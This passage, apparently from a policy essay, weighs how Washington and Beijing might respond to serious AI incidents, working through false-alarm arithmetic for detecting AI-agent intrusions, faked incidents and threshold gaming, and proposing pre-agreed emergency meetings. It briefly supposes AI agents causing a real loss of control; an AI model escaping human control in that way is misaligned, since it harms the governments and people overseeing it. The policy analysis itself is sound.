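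False alarms could be common too. Suppose there were 505 suspicious intrusions by AI agents in a year, and five involved a real loss of control. A test that caught four of the five and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would raise 54 alarms, 50 of them false. Officials who had paused their most valuable projects for the first dozen alarms would be slow to do so again. A country that was behind would also benefit from an alarm, and a criminal group or a third country might fake an incident to make both countries pause.

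Opponents of restraint could also use a trigger. Once the two governments had said what would make them slow down, a company could respond to any lesser warning by saying that the agreed threshold had not been reached.

These are strong objections to automatic limits but weaker ones to automatic meetings. Washington and Beijing could commit to convening their technical staff within, say, 48 hours of a serious incident to discuss a limit drafted in advance, which neither has promised to accept. A false alarm would then waste a few days, and a government could report its own accident without agreeing to a pause. The two leaders would still have to choose restraint while frightened and suspicious, but they would at least be arguing over a text that both had already read.
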